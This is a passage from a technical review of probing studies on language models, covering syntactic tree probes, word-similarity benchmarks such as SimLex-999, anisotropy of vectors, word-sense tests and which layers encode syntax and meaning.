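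On the last layer of a multilingual BERT, the parser-style probe had a higher UUAS than the original probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The original probe had a higher correlation between all predicted and true distances in all nine languages. When the researchers computed distances from the finished trees instead, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006.

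Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that each probe did best on the measure closest to its own training target. The structural probe's UUAS therefore understates how many links a linear map can recover. The 11-point difference is large for a change in the training loss alone. It is about half of BERT's 23-point lead over the random-weight baseline in the original experiment, though that experiment used a different layer and corpus. But the parser-style probe tests a weaker claim. Hewitt and Manning wanted to know whether the whole pattern of distances is a property of the vector space, and a probe can reach a high UUAS even if it isn't.

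### Nonsense words

Both probes could also have been using meaning to guess structure. Dogs chase cats and cats are small, so a probe might link these words because they often go together, even if the network had no information about the grammar of this sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test portion of a corpus of English web text with invented words that had the right endings, wherever their list of 1,361 such words had a match. The function words and the trees stayed the same. They trained the probes on normal text. If the probes relied only on syntax, the change should have made no difference.

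It lowered the parser-style probe's UUAS by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2. BERT still beat the best comparable baseline, static word vectors with added position information, by 20.4 points. On the structural probe, scored by distance correlation, BERT's lead over a tree made of the most frequent links for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 for linking neighbouring words.

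Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw a conclusion about the probes and leave open how much syntax the networks represent. A probe trained on ordinary sentences is likely to use clues from meaning, since they improve its accuracy there. Training it on nonsense sentences might have prevented this, but there were too few pseudowords to try. The invented words were also new to the networks, so their vectors may have been worse in ways unrelated to grammar. Still, the drop means that UUAS on normal text doesn't measure syntax alone. BERT's remaining 20-point lead is probably better evidence that the network represents syntax, because the nonsense sentences contained so few clues from meaning.

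They also object that an undirected tree without labels leaves out much of syntax. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others, so a probe can do well by favouring the common ones. Adding directions and the 36 link types in their corpus raises the number of possible trees to over a billion. This supports using the Polar Probe's stricter score, although none of these studies reports that score for nonsense words.

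### Distance, depth and the type of link

An average over a corpus also doesn't show which links the probe gets wrong. Most links in English join words close together, so a probe can score well while missing most of the long ones. This was a reason Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) built 80,000 artificial sentences for *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, in which they could vary one property at a time. They tested the structural and polar probes on the same layer of the same three networks as before.

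They first found that the probes favour nearby words. Adding adverbs to a simple sentence, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

The Polar Probe also made errors when another noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. It made more errors when the nouns agreed in number, so either could have been the verb's subject. The Stanford NLP Group had earlier shown four sentences in which the subject and verb stayed close in BERT despite plural nouns between them. The results differ partly because of the network. In the larger study,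 too, intervening nouns affected BERT less than the decoders. A decoder's vector for "mouse" can't reflect a verb that comes later.

Depth is the other main factor. In ordinary web text, accuracy fell as the head lay deeper in the tree. At ten links below the root, the probes were about as accurate as the network's original vectors without a probe. To separate depth from distance, the researchers used nested clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are always next to each other, yet accuracy on their link fell as the number of clauses around them grew. Distance mattered more than depth, however. Within any one of these sentences, accuracy was higher on the inner links than on the outer ones, because the outer subjects and verbs are further apart.

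The researchers measured how unexpected a word was by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the word in its context. Links between surprising words were about as easy to recover as links between expected ones. This is compatible with the nonsense-word results, because a surprising word, unlike an invented one, can still be familiar and have a well-trained vector.

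Diego-Simón and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures. The probe's training data consist mostly of links between neighbours, so $B$ may fit those best. The network may encode trees in a curved arrangement that no linear map can flatten. Or it may not encode the deep and distant links faithfully at all. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The parser comparison gives some support to the first, since it shows how much can depend on the probe's training, but it didn't test long links separately.

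Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, scored each of 42 link types separately in five models, including BERT and the six-billion-parameter decoder GPT-J. Passive auxiliaries, like "was" in "was eaten", and the parts of fixed expressions scored highest. Objects scored higher than subjects. The lowest scores were for links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Links of this kind are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries, so rarity doesn't explain their low scores.

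For BERT, three quantities accounted for 74% of the variation in how well the probe recovered different link types: the average distance between the linked words, the spread of that distance, and the diversity of the heads, with words of similar meaning counted as partly the same. The more diverse the heads of a link type, the worse the probe recovered it. The other four models showed the same pattern.

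This last result bears on whether the network represents a tree in the linguist's sense, because in a grammar "object of" is the same relation whatever the verb. If recovery depends on how similar the verbs are, the encoding is to some extent tied to particular words. Vigneaux and colleagues treat this dependence as a measure of the limits of abstraction in these models. It could also reflect a limit of the probe, which has to use the same linear map for every head. Either explanation would help explain why invented words impair recovery so much.

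### Distances that the annotated tree does not explain

All of these studies treat the annotators' tree as correct and measure how much of it the probe recovers. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) instead looked for differences in probe distance where the annotated distance stays the same. They trained structural probes on Universal Dependencies trees for 13 decoders from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Then they applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions like these.

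| Question | Embedded clause | Links from "what" to "him"/"he" | Links from "him"/"he" to "eat"/"ate" | Phase boundaries "what" crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | Bare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| What did she expect him to eat? | Infinitive | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| What did she think he ate? | Finite | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The last column is based on Noam Chomsky's theory that the grammar builds a sentence in stages, called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach only its outer edge. "What" starts out as the object of "eat" and has to pass through each phase on its way to the front of the sentence. A finite clause such as "he ate" contains two phases of its own, and an infinitive clause contains one. A bare clause contains none on the analysis that Chen and Chin adopt.

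In all 13 models, "what" and the embedded subject were furthest apart in the finite question, as the number of phases would suggest, whereas a probe that simply reproduced the annotated distances would give the same value for all three questions. More surprisingly, the embedded subject and its verb were closer together in the finite question than in the bare question, by 0.10 to 0.29 depending on the model, and further apart in the infinitive question, by 0.08 to 0.31. Both differences held at most layers in every model. They are small next to typical probe distances of 2 to 3, but their opposite signs rule out some simple explanations. Word distance could explain the result for the infinitive question, where "to" stands between "him" and "eat", but not the difference between the other two questions, where the subject and verb are adjacent. A rule that more structure means more distance also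 fails, because the finite clause has the most structure and the shortest distance between subject and verb.

This comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. "He ate" has a subject pronoun and a tensed verb and "him eat" has neither, so the shorter distance might reflect their grammatical forms. The main verbs also differ in meaning, so Chen and Chin repeated the test with "expect" in both the finite and the infinitive questions. Subject and verb were again closer in the finite one in all 13 models. However, the full sign reversal did not recur in four models, where the finite distance was now slightly larger than the bare one.

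The choice of annotation might also explain part of the result. Chen and Chin checked their distances with an automatic parser that treats "him" in "expect him to eat" as the subject of "eat". They acknowledge another analysis, in which "him" is the object of "expect" and so two links from "eat". If the probe's training trees follow that second analysis, as the Universal Dependencies guidelines recommend, the probe has learned to place "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat". That would explain the finite result without phases, but it would not explain the result for the other pair. In those trees, "what" is three links from "him" in the infinitive question and two from "he" in the finite one, yet the models placed "what" closer to "him" than to "he".

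The strongest test was an intervention called activation patching. Chen and Chin ran a model on an infinitive question and, at an early layer, replaced the vector of the main verb, such as "expect", with the vector of a verb such as "think" from the matching finite question. They then measured the two distances at later layers. The words of the question never changed, so neither "to" nor the pronoun's form could cause any effect. If later layers use the main verb's vector to identify what kind of clause follows, "what" and "him" should move apart while "him" and "eat" move together. Patching in the other direction should do the reverse.

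All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models. In another three, both distances changed as predicted, but only for one direction of patching. In the remaining two, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the change in distance between "what" and the subject had the wrong sign for both directions of patching. Swapping in a verb of the same class had smaller effects with no consistent sign. The criterion was fairly lenient because Chen and Chin used the largest significant change within a band of three layers, though they had chosen the band from the unpatched results. They can't explain why some models depart from the pattern.

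The patching result is good evidence that in most of these models the main verb's vector influences how later layers arrange the clause that follows, in a way that the annotated distances don't capture. It is weaker evidence for phases. The theory is about which grammatical operations are possible, not about vectors, so Chen and Chin had to add the assumption that words inside the same completed phase have more similar representations. Even with that assumption, a finite clause has a phase boundary between its subject and verb, which should make their vectors less similar, and a larger phase containing both, which should make them more similar. The observed sign follows only if the second effect is larger, and nothing in the theory requires that. Chen and Chin call phases one possible explanation. A simpler one is that the models encode whether a verb like "think" or "expect" takes a finite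 clause or an infinitive, which any grammar of English would include. The experiment also measured only the probe's distances between later vectors, so it doesn't show whether the models' choice of the next word depends on those distances.

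## Do the internal states place similar words close together?

Words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, both in static word vectors and in the internal states of language models. But opposites, words that merely occur together, such as "coffee" and "cup", and uses of the same word with unrelated meanings also have similar vectors. In many networks, even random words have a high cosine similarity, so a raw value means little without a baseline.

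### Scoring vectors against human ratings

In the standard test, researchers take word pairs that people have rated, compute the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors, and check whether the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the ratings. For vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

so only their directions count, not their lengths. Suppose a network's vectors are $(4,3)$ for "car", $(3,4)$ for "automobile", $(0,1)$ for "bike", $(1,0)$ for "petrol", $(-3,4)$ for "cup" and $(-12,5)$ for "coffee". For "car" and "automobile", the top of the fraction is $4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4 = 24$ and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The table adds invented ratings from two groups of people. One group judged how similar the two things are, the other how related.

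| Pair | Rated similarity | Rated relatedness | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, automobile | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.96 |
| car, bike | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| car, petrol | 2.0 | 6.5 | 0.80 |
| coffee, cup | 1.5 | 7.0 | 0.86 |
| car, cup | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

No particular cosine corresponds to a rating of 6, so researchers compare only the order of the pairs, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are $n$ pairs without ties, and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks,

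$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. "Coffee, cup" ranks second by cosine and "car, bike" ranks fourth. These positions are swapped in the similarity ratings, so $d = 2$ for each pair and $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. The relatedness ratings give the same order as the cosines, so $\rho = 1$. The same vectors can therefore score 0.6 or 1, depending on whether the raters judged similarity or relatedness.

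### Similar or merely related?

For years, WordSim-353 was the most popular set of word-similarity ratings. Raters scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, but the instructions described the top of the scale as "very closely related" and counted opposites as similar. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015) point out that "coffee" and "cup" scored 6.81, higher than "car" and "train", even though cars and trains both have wheels and windows and share a purpose.

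SimLex-999 separates similarity from association. It includes 900 pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, so all of these pairs are associated, but only some are similar. The other 99 pairs are unassociated. The instructions to raters explained similarity using synonyms. "Clothes" and "closet" score 1.96 on SimLex-999 and 8.00 on WordSim-353, while "coast" and "shore" score about 9 on both.

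Vectors from word2vec's skip-gram method, trained on a billion words of Wikipedia, reached a correlation of only 0.37 with SimLex-999. Another model of that period had reached 0.71 on WordSim-353. All the models that Hill and colleagues tested captured association better than similarity, and they had most trouble with pairs that are strongly associated but not similar. This fits how such models learn, because they use nearby words, and "car" and "petrol" often occur near each other. Models that learned from grammatically linked words instead did better. Two nouns that can both be the object of "drive" are probably alike, whereas two nouns that occur in the same sentence may only be associated.

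A model can meaningfully score above the average correlation between two raters, which is 0.67 for SimLex-999 and 0.61 for WordSim-353, although researchers often treat that figure as the upper limit. The model is scored against an average over many people (at least 36 for each pair in SimLex-999), which is far more stable than one person's judgment. If the raters' errors are independent, two such averages should correlate at about 0.99. A single rater correlates at 0.78 with the average of the others, and a system that combined several kinds of word vectors with two lexical databases has reached 0.76. The average may still hide a minority who understood similarity differently, because Hill and colleagues excluded 99 of their 500 raters, some of them for agreeing too little with the rest.

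### Opposites and classifiers over pairs

"Hot" and "cold" fit into most of the same sentences, so a network that learns by predicting words tends to give them similar vectors, often nearly as close as those of synonyms. This closeness would count as a success on WordSim-353 and a failure on SimLex-999. It is right in one sense, because both are adjectives that describe temperature. But a cosine sums agreement over all the numbers in the vectors, so one crucial difference has little effect. If "hot" is $(3,3,1)$ and "cold" is $(3,3,-1)$, their cosine is $17/19$, or 0.89, even though the third number separates them perfectly.

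A supervised classifier can give that number more weight. It takes both words' vectors, either placed end to end or combined into their absolute difference, and learns from labeled examples to predict how the words are related, such as whether they are synonyms or antonyms. In the example, the third number of the absolute difference is 2 for "hot" and "cold", and 0 for two words on the same side of the temperature scale, so a linear probe could use it.

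A linear probe on two word vectors placed end to end can't separate the pairs "hot, cold" and "cold, hot" from "hot, hot" and "cold, cold". It adds a score for the first word to a score for the second, so its totals for the first two pairs have the same sum as its totals for the other two. The first two totals therefore can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. A multilayer perceptron can separate them, but it also has more capacity to memorise the words in its training pairs.

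In 2012, Turney trained a classifier on the outputs of two static vector models, one designed for similarity and one for association. According to Hill and colleagues, the classifier was 61% accurate at predicting whether two words were similar, associated or both.

Analogies also test whether vectors encode relations in some form other than closeness. Adding the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" to the vector for "king" should give a point near "queen". Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tried this on a large set of analogies in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. With the simplest method, ADA-002, an OpenAI model built to turn text into vectors, got 41% right, word2vec got 32%, and Llama-3 got 5%. Yet the cosines from ADA-002 barely distinguished related words from random pairs. Vectors can therefore contain information about how words are related even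 when cosine separates related and random pairs poorly.

### Which vector should stand for a word?

Datasets of similarity ratings list words without sentences, but a contextual network gives the same word different vectors in different sentences. Mahajan and colleagues ran each word through the network alone and took its vector from the last layer. If the network split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. This method is simple, but a word on its own is an unusual input for a language model. The alternative is to combine the word's vectors from many sentences, usually by averaging them.

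Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, summarised each word's vectors by the single direction that accounts for more of their variation than any other. The resulting static vectors beat GloVe on many word-vector benchmarks. Yet after an adjustment for how alike all vectors are, that direction explained on average less than 5% of the variation among a word's occurrences. A vector can evidently summarise a word well while leaving out nearly everything specific to the word's individual uses.

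The choice of layer affects the cosines too. Ethayarajh computed the average cosine between randomly chosen word occurrences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy, and picture the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

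The usual correction is to subtract the average cosine between random words at the same layer. Suppose a word's occurrences have an average cosine of 0.95 with each other. If random words average 0, context hardly changes the word's vector. But if random words average 0.99, the corrected value is −0.04, and the word's occurrences are less alike than random words are.

This also makes it hard to interpret the high cosines that networks give to synonyms. In *FreeRet*, a study of using language models for search, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosines of 250 synonym pairs in the last few layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a model for text and images. The cosine stayed around 0.94 until the network's last processing step, where it fell to 0.87. They infer that this step, which prepares the vector for choosing the next word, erases some of the meaning. But the relevant measure is how much higher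 the cosine is for synonyms than for random pairs. If the cosine for random pairs fell even more, that gap would be wider after the last step than before it.

Subtracting a constant from every cosine doesn't change the order of the pairs, so it doesn't affect a Spearman correlation. But anisotropy can change the order. Suppose every vector in the first worked example had 10 as a third number. The cosines in the table would become, from top to bottom, 0.99, 0.92, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.80. The correlation with the similarity ratings would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and the correlation with the relatedness ratings would fall from 1 to 0.7, although the extra number is the same for every word and carries no information. To undo this, researchers must remove the shared part of the vectors before computing cosines, for example by subtracting the average vector. Mahajan and colleagues did this for 80,000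 words, which brought the average cosine close to zero for ADA-002 and PaLM's embedding model but only partly reduced it for Llama and Mistral.

How often a word occurs, and where, can also distort distances. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable vectors, although they are not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. He concluded that the variation is driven by the variety of a word's contexts rather than its number of meanings, and very common words appear in the most varied contexts. A large distance between two occurrences of a word is therefore weak evidence that it has two senses.

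### The Word-in-Context test

The Word-in-Context dataset tests word senses directly. Each item has two sentences that contain the same word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Guessing gets 50% right and people get about 80%.

Liu et al. (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, used cosines to test Llama-2. They counted a word as having the same meaning in two sentences if the cosine between its two vectors exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold separately for each layer on 638 items and tested it on another 1,400. Llama-2 is a decoder, so in "the bank of the river" its vector for "bank" can't reflect "river", which comes later. To get around this, a second version gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the word's vector from the second copy. In a third, they prompted the model to give the word's meaning in one word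 and took the vector at the final colon of the prompt. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, with and without standardising the vectors to reduce anisotropy.

| Vector | Raw | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, word in its sentence | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Llama-2, sentence repeated | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama-2, prompt for the meaning | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| BERT (large) | 67.8% | 71.0% |

Repeating the sentence closed most of the gap to BERT, so Llama-2's main disadvantage was that it couldn't see the context to the right of the word. Standardising helped in every case, by up to 3.8 points. Subtracting a constant from all the cosines would not have changed these scores, because the threshold would have shifted by the same amount.

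Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, tested Llama models that had been further trained to use the words on both sides of a given word. Some of the models were then trained with contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. The researchers used vectors from the last layer to train small perceptrons on 1,120 Word-in-Context items and test them on 280.

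With the cosine as the perceptron's only input, a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama scored 57.5%. Two-way attention lowered its score to 51.8%, and adding contrastive learning on labeled sentence pairs raised it to 65.0%. The same two changes took the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 53.6% to 58.2% and then to 61.8%. BERT (large) scored 67.9%. With only 280 test items, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the opposite effects of two-way attention in the two Llama models may be noise. The gain from contrastive learning is more convincing because it occurred in both. Llama-2's low starting score is probably partly due to the choice of layer, since Liu et al. got 60.9% from its raw cosines at layer 6.

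Feng and colleagues also tried linear probes on the two vectors placed end to end. These scored between 50% and 56% for all ten models, as expected for a probe that can't compare the two halves of its input. On BERT (large), this probe scored exactly 50%, while the cosine alone scored 66%. A researcher who had tried only the combined vectors might have concluded that BERT's vectors contain no information about word senses.

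Anisotropy was a poor guide to quality. Of the versions of the smaller Llama that Feng and colleagues compared, the one trained with contrastive learning on labeled pairs had the highest cosines between random words, yet it did best on this test. Raw cosines are hard to interpret when all the vectors point in similar directions, but the vectors can still hold plenty of information about meaning.

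### When word form outweighs meaning

Closeness in the internal states does not always follow meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that two different senses of one word, such as "bank" in a sentence about money and "bank" in a sentence about a river, were more alike on average than two synonyms. This held in all nine transformers tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The test used 407 ambiguous words from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, the average cosine was 0.117 for two senses of one word and 0.076 for two synonyms.

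Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations inside each layer's processing units rather than the hidden states that pass between layers, so their cosines aren't comparable with the others in this section. In GPT-2, the advantage of shared form over shared meaning shrank with depth, from 74% to 29% of the difference between the most similar kind of pair (same word, same sense) and the least similar (unrelated words). The advantage correlated only weakly with word frequency (0.15), so frequency is unlikely to explain it.

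The activations did contain information about word senses. For 20 ambiguous words, a linear classifier identified the sense with 89.8% accuracy from the quarter of GPT-2's units that best separated the senses. The influence of word form was also concentrated in a few dimensions. Removing 20 dimensions, at most 1% of the total, cut the advantage of shared form over shared meaning by 37–51%, and removing 50 reversed it. As with "hot" and "cold", overall similarity mostly reflected something other than the distinction of interest, but a classifier could still find that distinction.

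Whole sentences show the same effect. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that used mostly the same words but meant something else. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 sometimes failed at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Models trained to measure similarity passed almost every time when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did much worse when it changed only a property, such as a colour, or who did what to whom. Mahajan and colleagues similarly found that replacing a word with its opposite barely changed the vector of a later word in the sentence. That is less clearly a fault, since "soup" means the same after "hot" as after "cold".

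Two senses of a word can also move closer together in the late layers while the model's predictions for them move apart. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured this in three decoders with pairs like "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". They used cosine distance (1 minus the cosine). The values are means for GPT-2 and medians for the others.

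| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The researchers read off the model's next-word predictions at every layer, and the predictions for the two sentences differed most in the late layers. When they moved the word's late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the vector came from. They conclude that the late layers still distinguish the senses, but in a form that cosines capture less and less. This could explain an earlier finding by Capone and colleagues (2024) that chat models' similarity ratings for ambiguous words tracked human ratings moderately well but correlated only weakly with the models' internal cosines.

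The result of moving the vectors is less informative than it looks, because a model computes its next word from the last layer's vector at that position, so late-layer vectors would determine the prediction however close together they were. It is also unclear how much of the distance is due to meaning. A decoder uses only the preceding words as context, and in the first sentence only "The" comes before "bank", so the distance partly reflects different contexts rather than different meanings. As a control, Scott and colleagues reordered sentences, comparing "The cat chased the mouse" with "The mouse chased the cat", for example. The distances in Llama were much smaller there, between 0.11 and 0.22, which rules out word order as the main cause. But these sentences share all their words, unlike the two about banks. A stricter control would use the same word with the same meaning in two unrelated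 sentences.

Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, describe a measure with such a comparison built in. For each occurrence of a word, let $a$ be its average distance to other occurrences in the same group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. The silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

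The score is close to 1 if the groups are well separated and around 0 if they overlap completely. The groups come from the subjects of Wikipedia articles, for example "current" in physics and in economics, so nobody has to label senses by hand. But subject is only a rough substitute for sense. An unambiguous word like "increase" might also have different vectors in physics and economics, so we would need its score to judge how much of the separation for "current" is due to meaning.

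## In which layers do syntax and word meaning appear, and can they be separated?

Probes can usually recover grammar from every layer of a language model, most easily from the middle ones. The identity of individual words is clearest in the first layers, while the meaning of a whole sentence emerges later. These ranges overlap heavily, so syntax appears before meaning only on average, if at all. Researchers can partly separate syntax from meaning. In one very large model, removing a sentence's meaning from its vector left its syntax almost intact, but removing its syntax worsened results on one of two measures of meaning.

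### Locating a property

The simplest way to locate a property is to train a separate probe on each layer and see which one scores highest. Another is to give a single probe a mixture of all the layers:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_\ell.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a word's vector at layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the starting vector. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts them together with the probe, so the layers that help most should get the largest weights. The centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$, reduces these weights to one number. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 on layers 1 to 4, it is 2.9. But neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so training may give one a larger weight than another for no important reason.

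Cumulative scoring measures how much each layer adds. The researcher trains one probe on layer 0, another on a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on, and records the gain $\Delta_\ell$ from adding each layer. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Suppose probes that reach up to layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 80, 90, 94 and 95. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is $(10 + 8 + 3)/15 = 1.4$. The highest score comes at layer 3, although most of the improvement comes at layer 1.

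### The pipeline claim

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, applied the mixing weights and cumulative scoring to BERT. Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions referred to the same person or thing. Tenney and colleagues found that the layers most relevant to these tasks came in the same order, although nobody had built that order into BERT.

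They claimed this order only for averages over many sentences. In individual sentences, BERT could resolve an ambiguity late, or revise an early decision when later layers added information. For example, it might determine a word's part of speech only after determining the word's role in the sentence.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this study and another from 2019 that had placed surface features in BERT's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They found the evidence for such a separation inconclusive. Using a probe that also accounted for a word's position, the stage of training and the random seed, they found stronger regularities than layer depth alone could explain.

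*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models, provides the broadest evidence on where syntax appears. Fifty-six of the papers used probes and reported where syntactic information was easiest to recover, most often naming the middle layers. They typically described syntactic information as strongest in these layers, but not limited to them. Graichen and colleagues therefore think gradual, overlapping change describes the layers better than separate processing stages do.

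This count is only a rough guide. The reviewers found the line between "middle" and "upper" layers somewhat subjective, and it varied from study to study. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in their database, and 69% of the papers tested only English. The review also covers only syntax, so it can't show whether meaning appears in later layers than syntax does.

### Inflection lasts, but word identity fades

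*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) probed 25 models in six languages for a word's lexeme, which is the dictionary word behind the form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on English text at five depths, from the starting vectors (0%) to the last layer (100%).

| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
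|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT (base) | Lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Inflection | 93.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Lexeme | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Accuracy on inflection was about 90% or higher at every depth in every model tested on English. Accuracy on the lexeme fell with depth, most sharply in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep inflection because it limits which forms can come next, and represent the identity of individual words less as the vectors include more context. They acknowledge that the lexeme task is also harder, because it has far more classes, many of them rare. That could explain why lexeme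 scores are lower overall, but difficulty alone can't explain why they fall with depth, because the task is the same at every layer.

They also report that selectivity for the lexeme stayed close to zero, and they conclude that the high early scores mostly reflect surface correlations. This result is hard to interpret because a probe that can identify the form "walked" has enough information to predict both its lexeme and its random control label. We would therefore expect low selectivity even if the vectors identified every word perfectly.

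Li and Subramani's summary, that word identity weakens with depth, fits BERT better than it fits several newer decoders. In Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, accuracy on the lexeme was lower halfway up the network than three-quarters of the way up. Rizwan and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with a linear probe that predicted the exact input token (a word or word piece). Its accuracy was very high in the first layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before dropping again near the end.

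Rizwan and colleagues also used each layer's vectors for tasks that depend on what a text means, such as finding relevant documents and judging whether two sentences are similar. On most of these tasks, performance stalled or fell in the layers about 40–60% of the way through the network and recovered in later layers, so the dip in word identity did not coincide with a gain in meaning. They warn against assuming that layers progress smoothly from representing words to representing meaning.

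Li and Subramani also tested whether they could change the inflection that a vector encodes, a technique called steering. To turn a past tense into an "-ing" form, they computed the difference between the average vectors of the two categories and added a multiple of it to the vector of a word like "jumped". In most models, this changed the predicted inflection in 98–100% of cases at every layer. But the prediction came from their own linear probe, and they didn't check whether the model's output changed. A large enough step towards one category's average will usually change a linear probe's prediction, whether or not the model's later layers respond to it. The result supports the claim that inflection has a simple linear layout, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

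The paper's abstract also reports that steering worked less well in models whose middle layers compress the vectors into few dimensions, even though probes stayed accurate there. The detailed results fit this claim poorly. The compression was sharpest in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but the only clear drop in steering effectiveness the paper describes was in DeBERTa, an encoder that compresses its vectors gradually.

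### Why the best layer is a weak guide

The probing score for inflection in BERT is 93.4% on the starting vectors, 97.1% a quarter of the way up, and highest in the middle layers, at 97.7%. The usual method places inflection in the middle layers because the score peaks there, but the curve is so flat that a different sample of sentences or a different random seed could move the peak by several layers.

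Even a clear peak in probe performance doesn't show which layer computed the property. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so information can persist through many layers after the one that produced it. The best layer for a linear probe may be the one where other information interferes least. A stronger probe might do equally well on an earlier layer, where the same information is harder for a linear probe to extract.

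The order in which tasks peak across the layers can also reflect how much text each task requires. A word's part of speech often depends on its neighbours, while linking "she" to a name may require information from several sentences back. If information from distant words takes more layers to arrive, pronoun linking will peak later whether or not the network handles grammar before meaning. A parsing dataset with longer links between words could then move the peak for syntax to a later layer in the same network.

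### Removing syntax or meaning from a sentence

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, removed syntax or meaning from a sentence's vector and measured what remained. Their main model was the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They had chatbots write about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, based on 96 sequences of parts of speech. The chatbots then wrote matching sentences of three kinds, shown here for "We must carefully observe the rules".

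| Match | What it shares with the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax twin | Sequence of parts of speech | We can barely see the stars |
| Paraphrase | Meaning | The rules must be followed with care |
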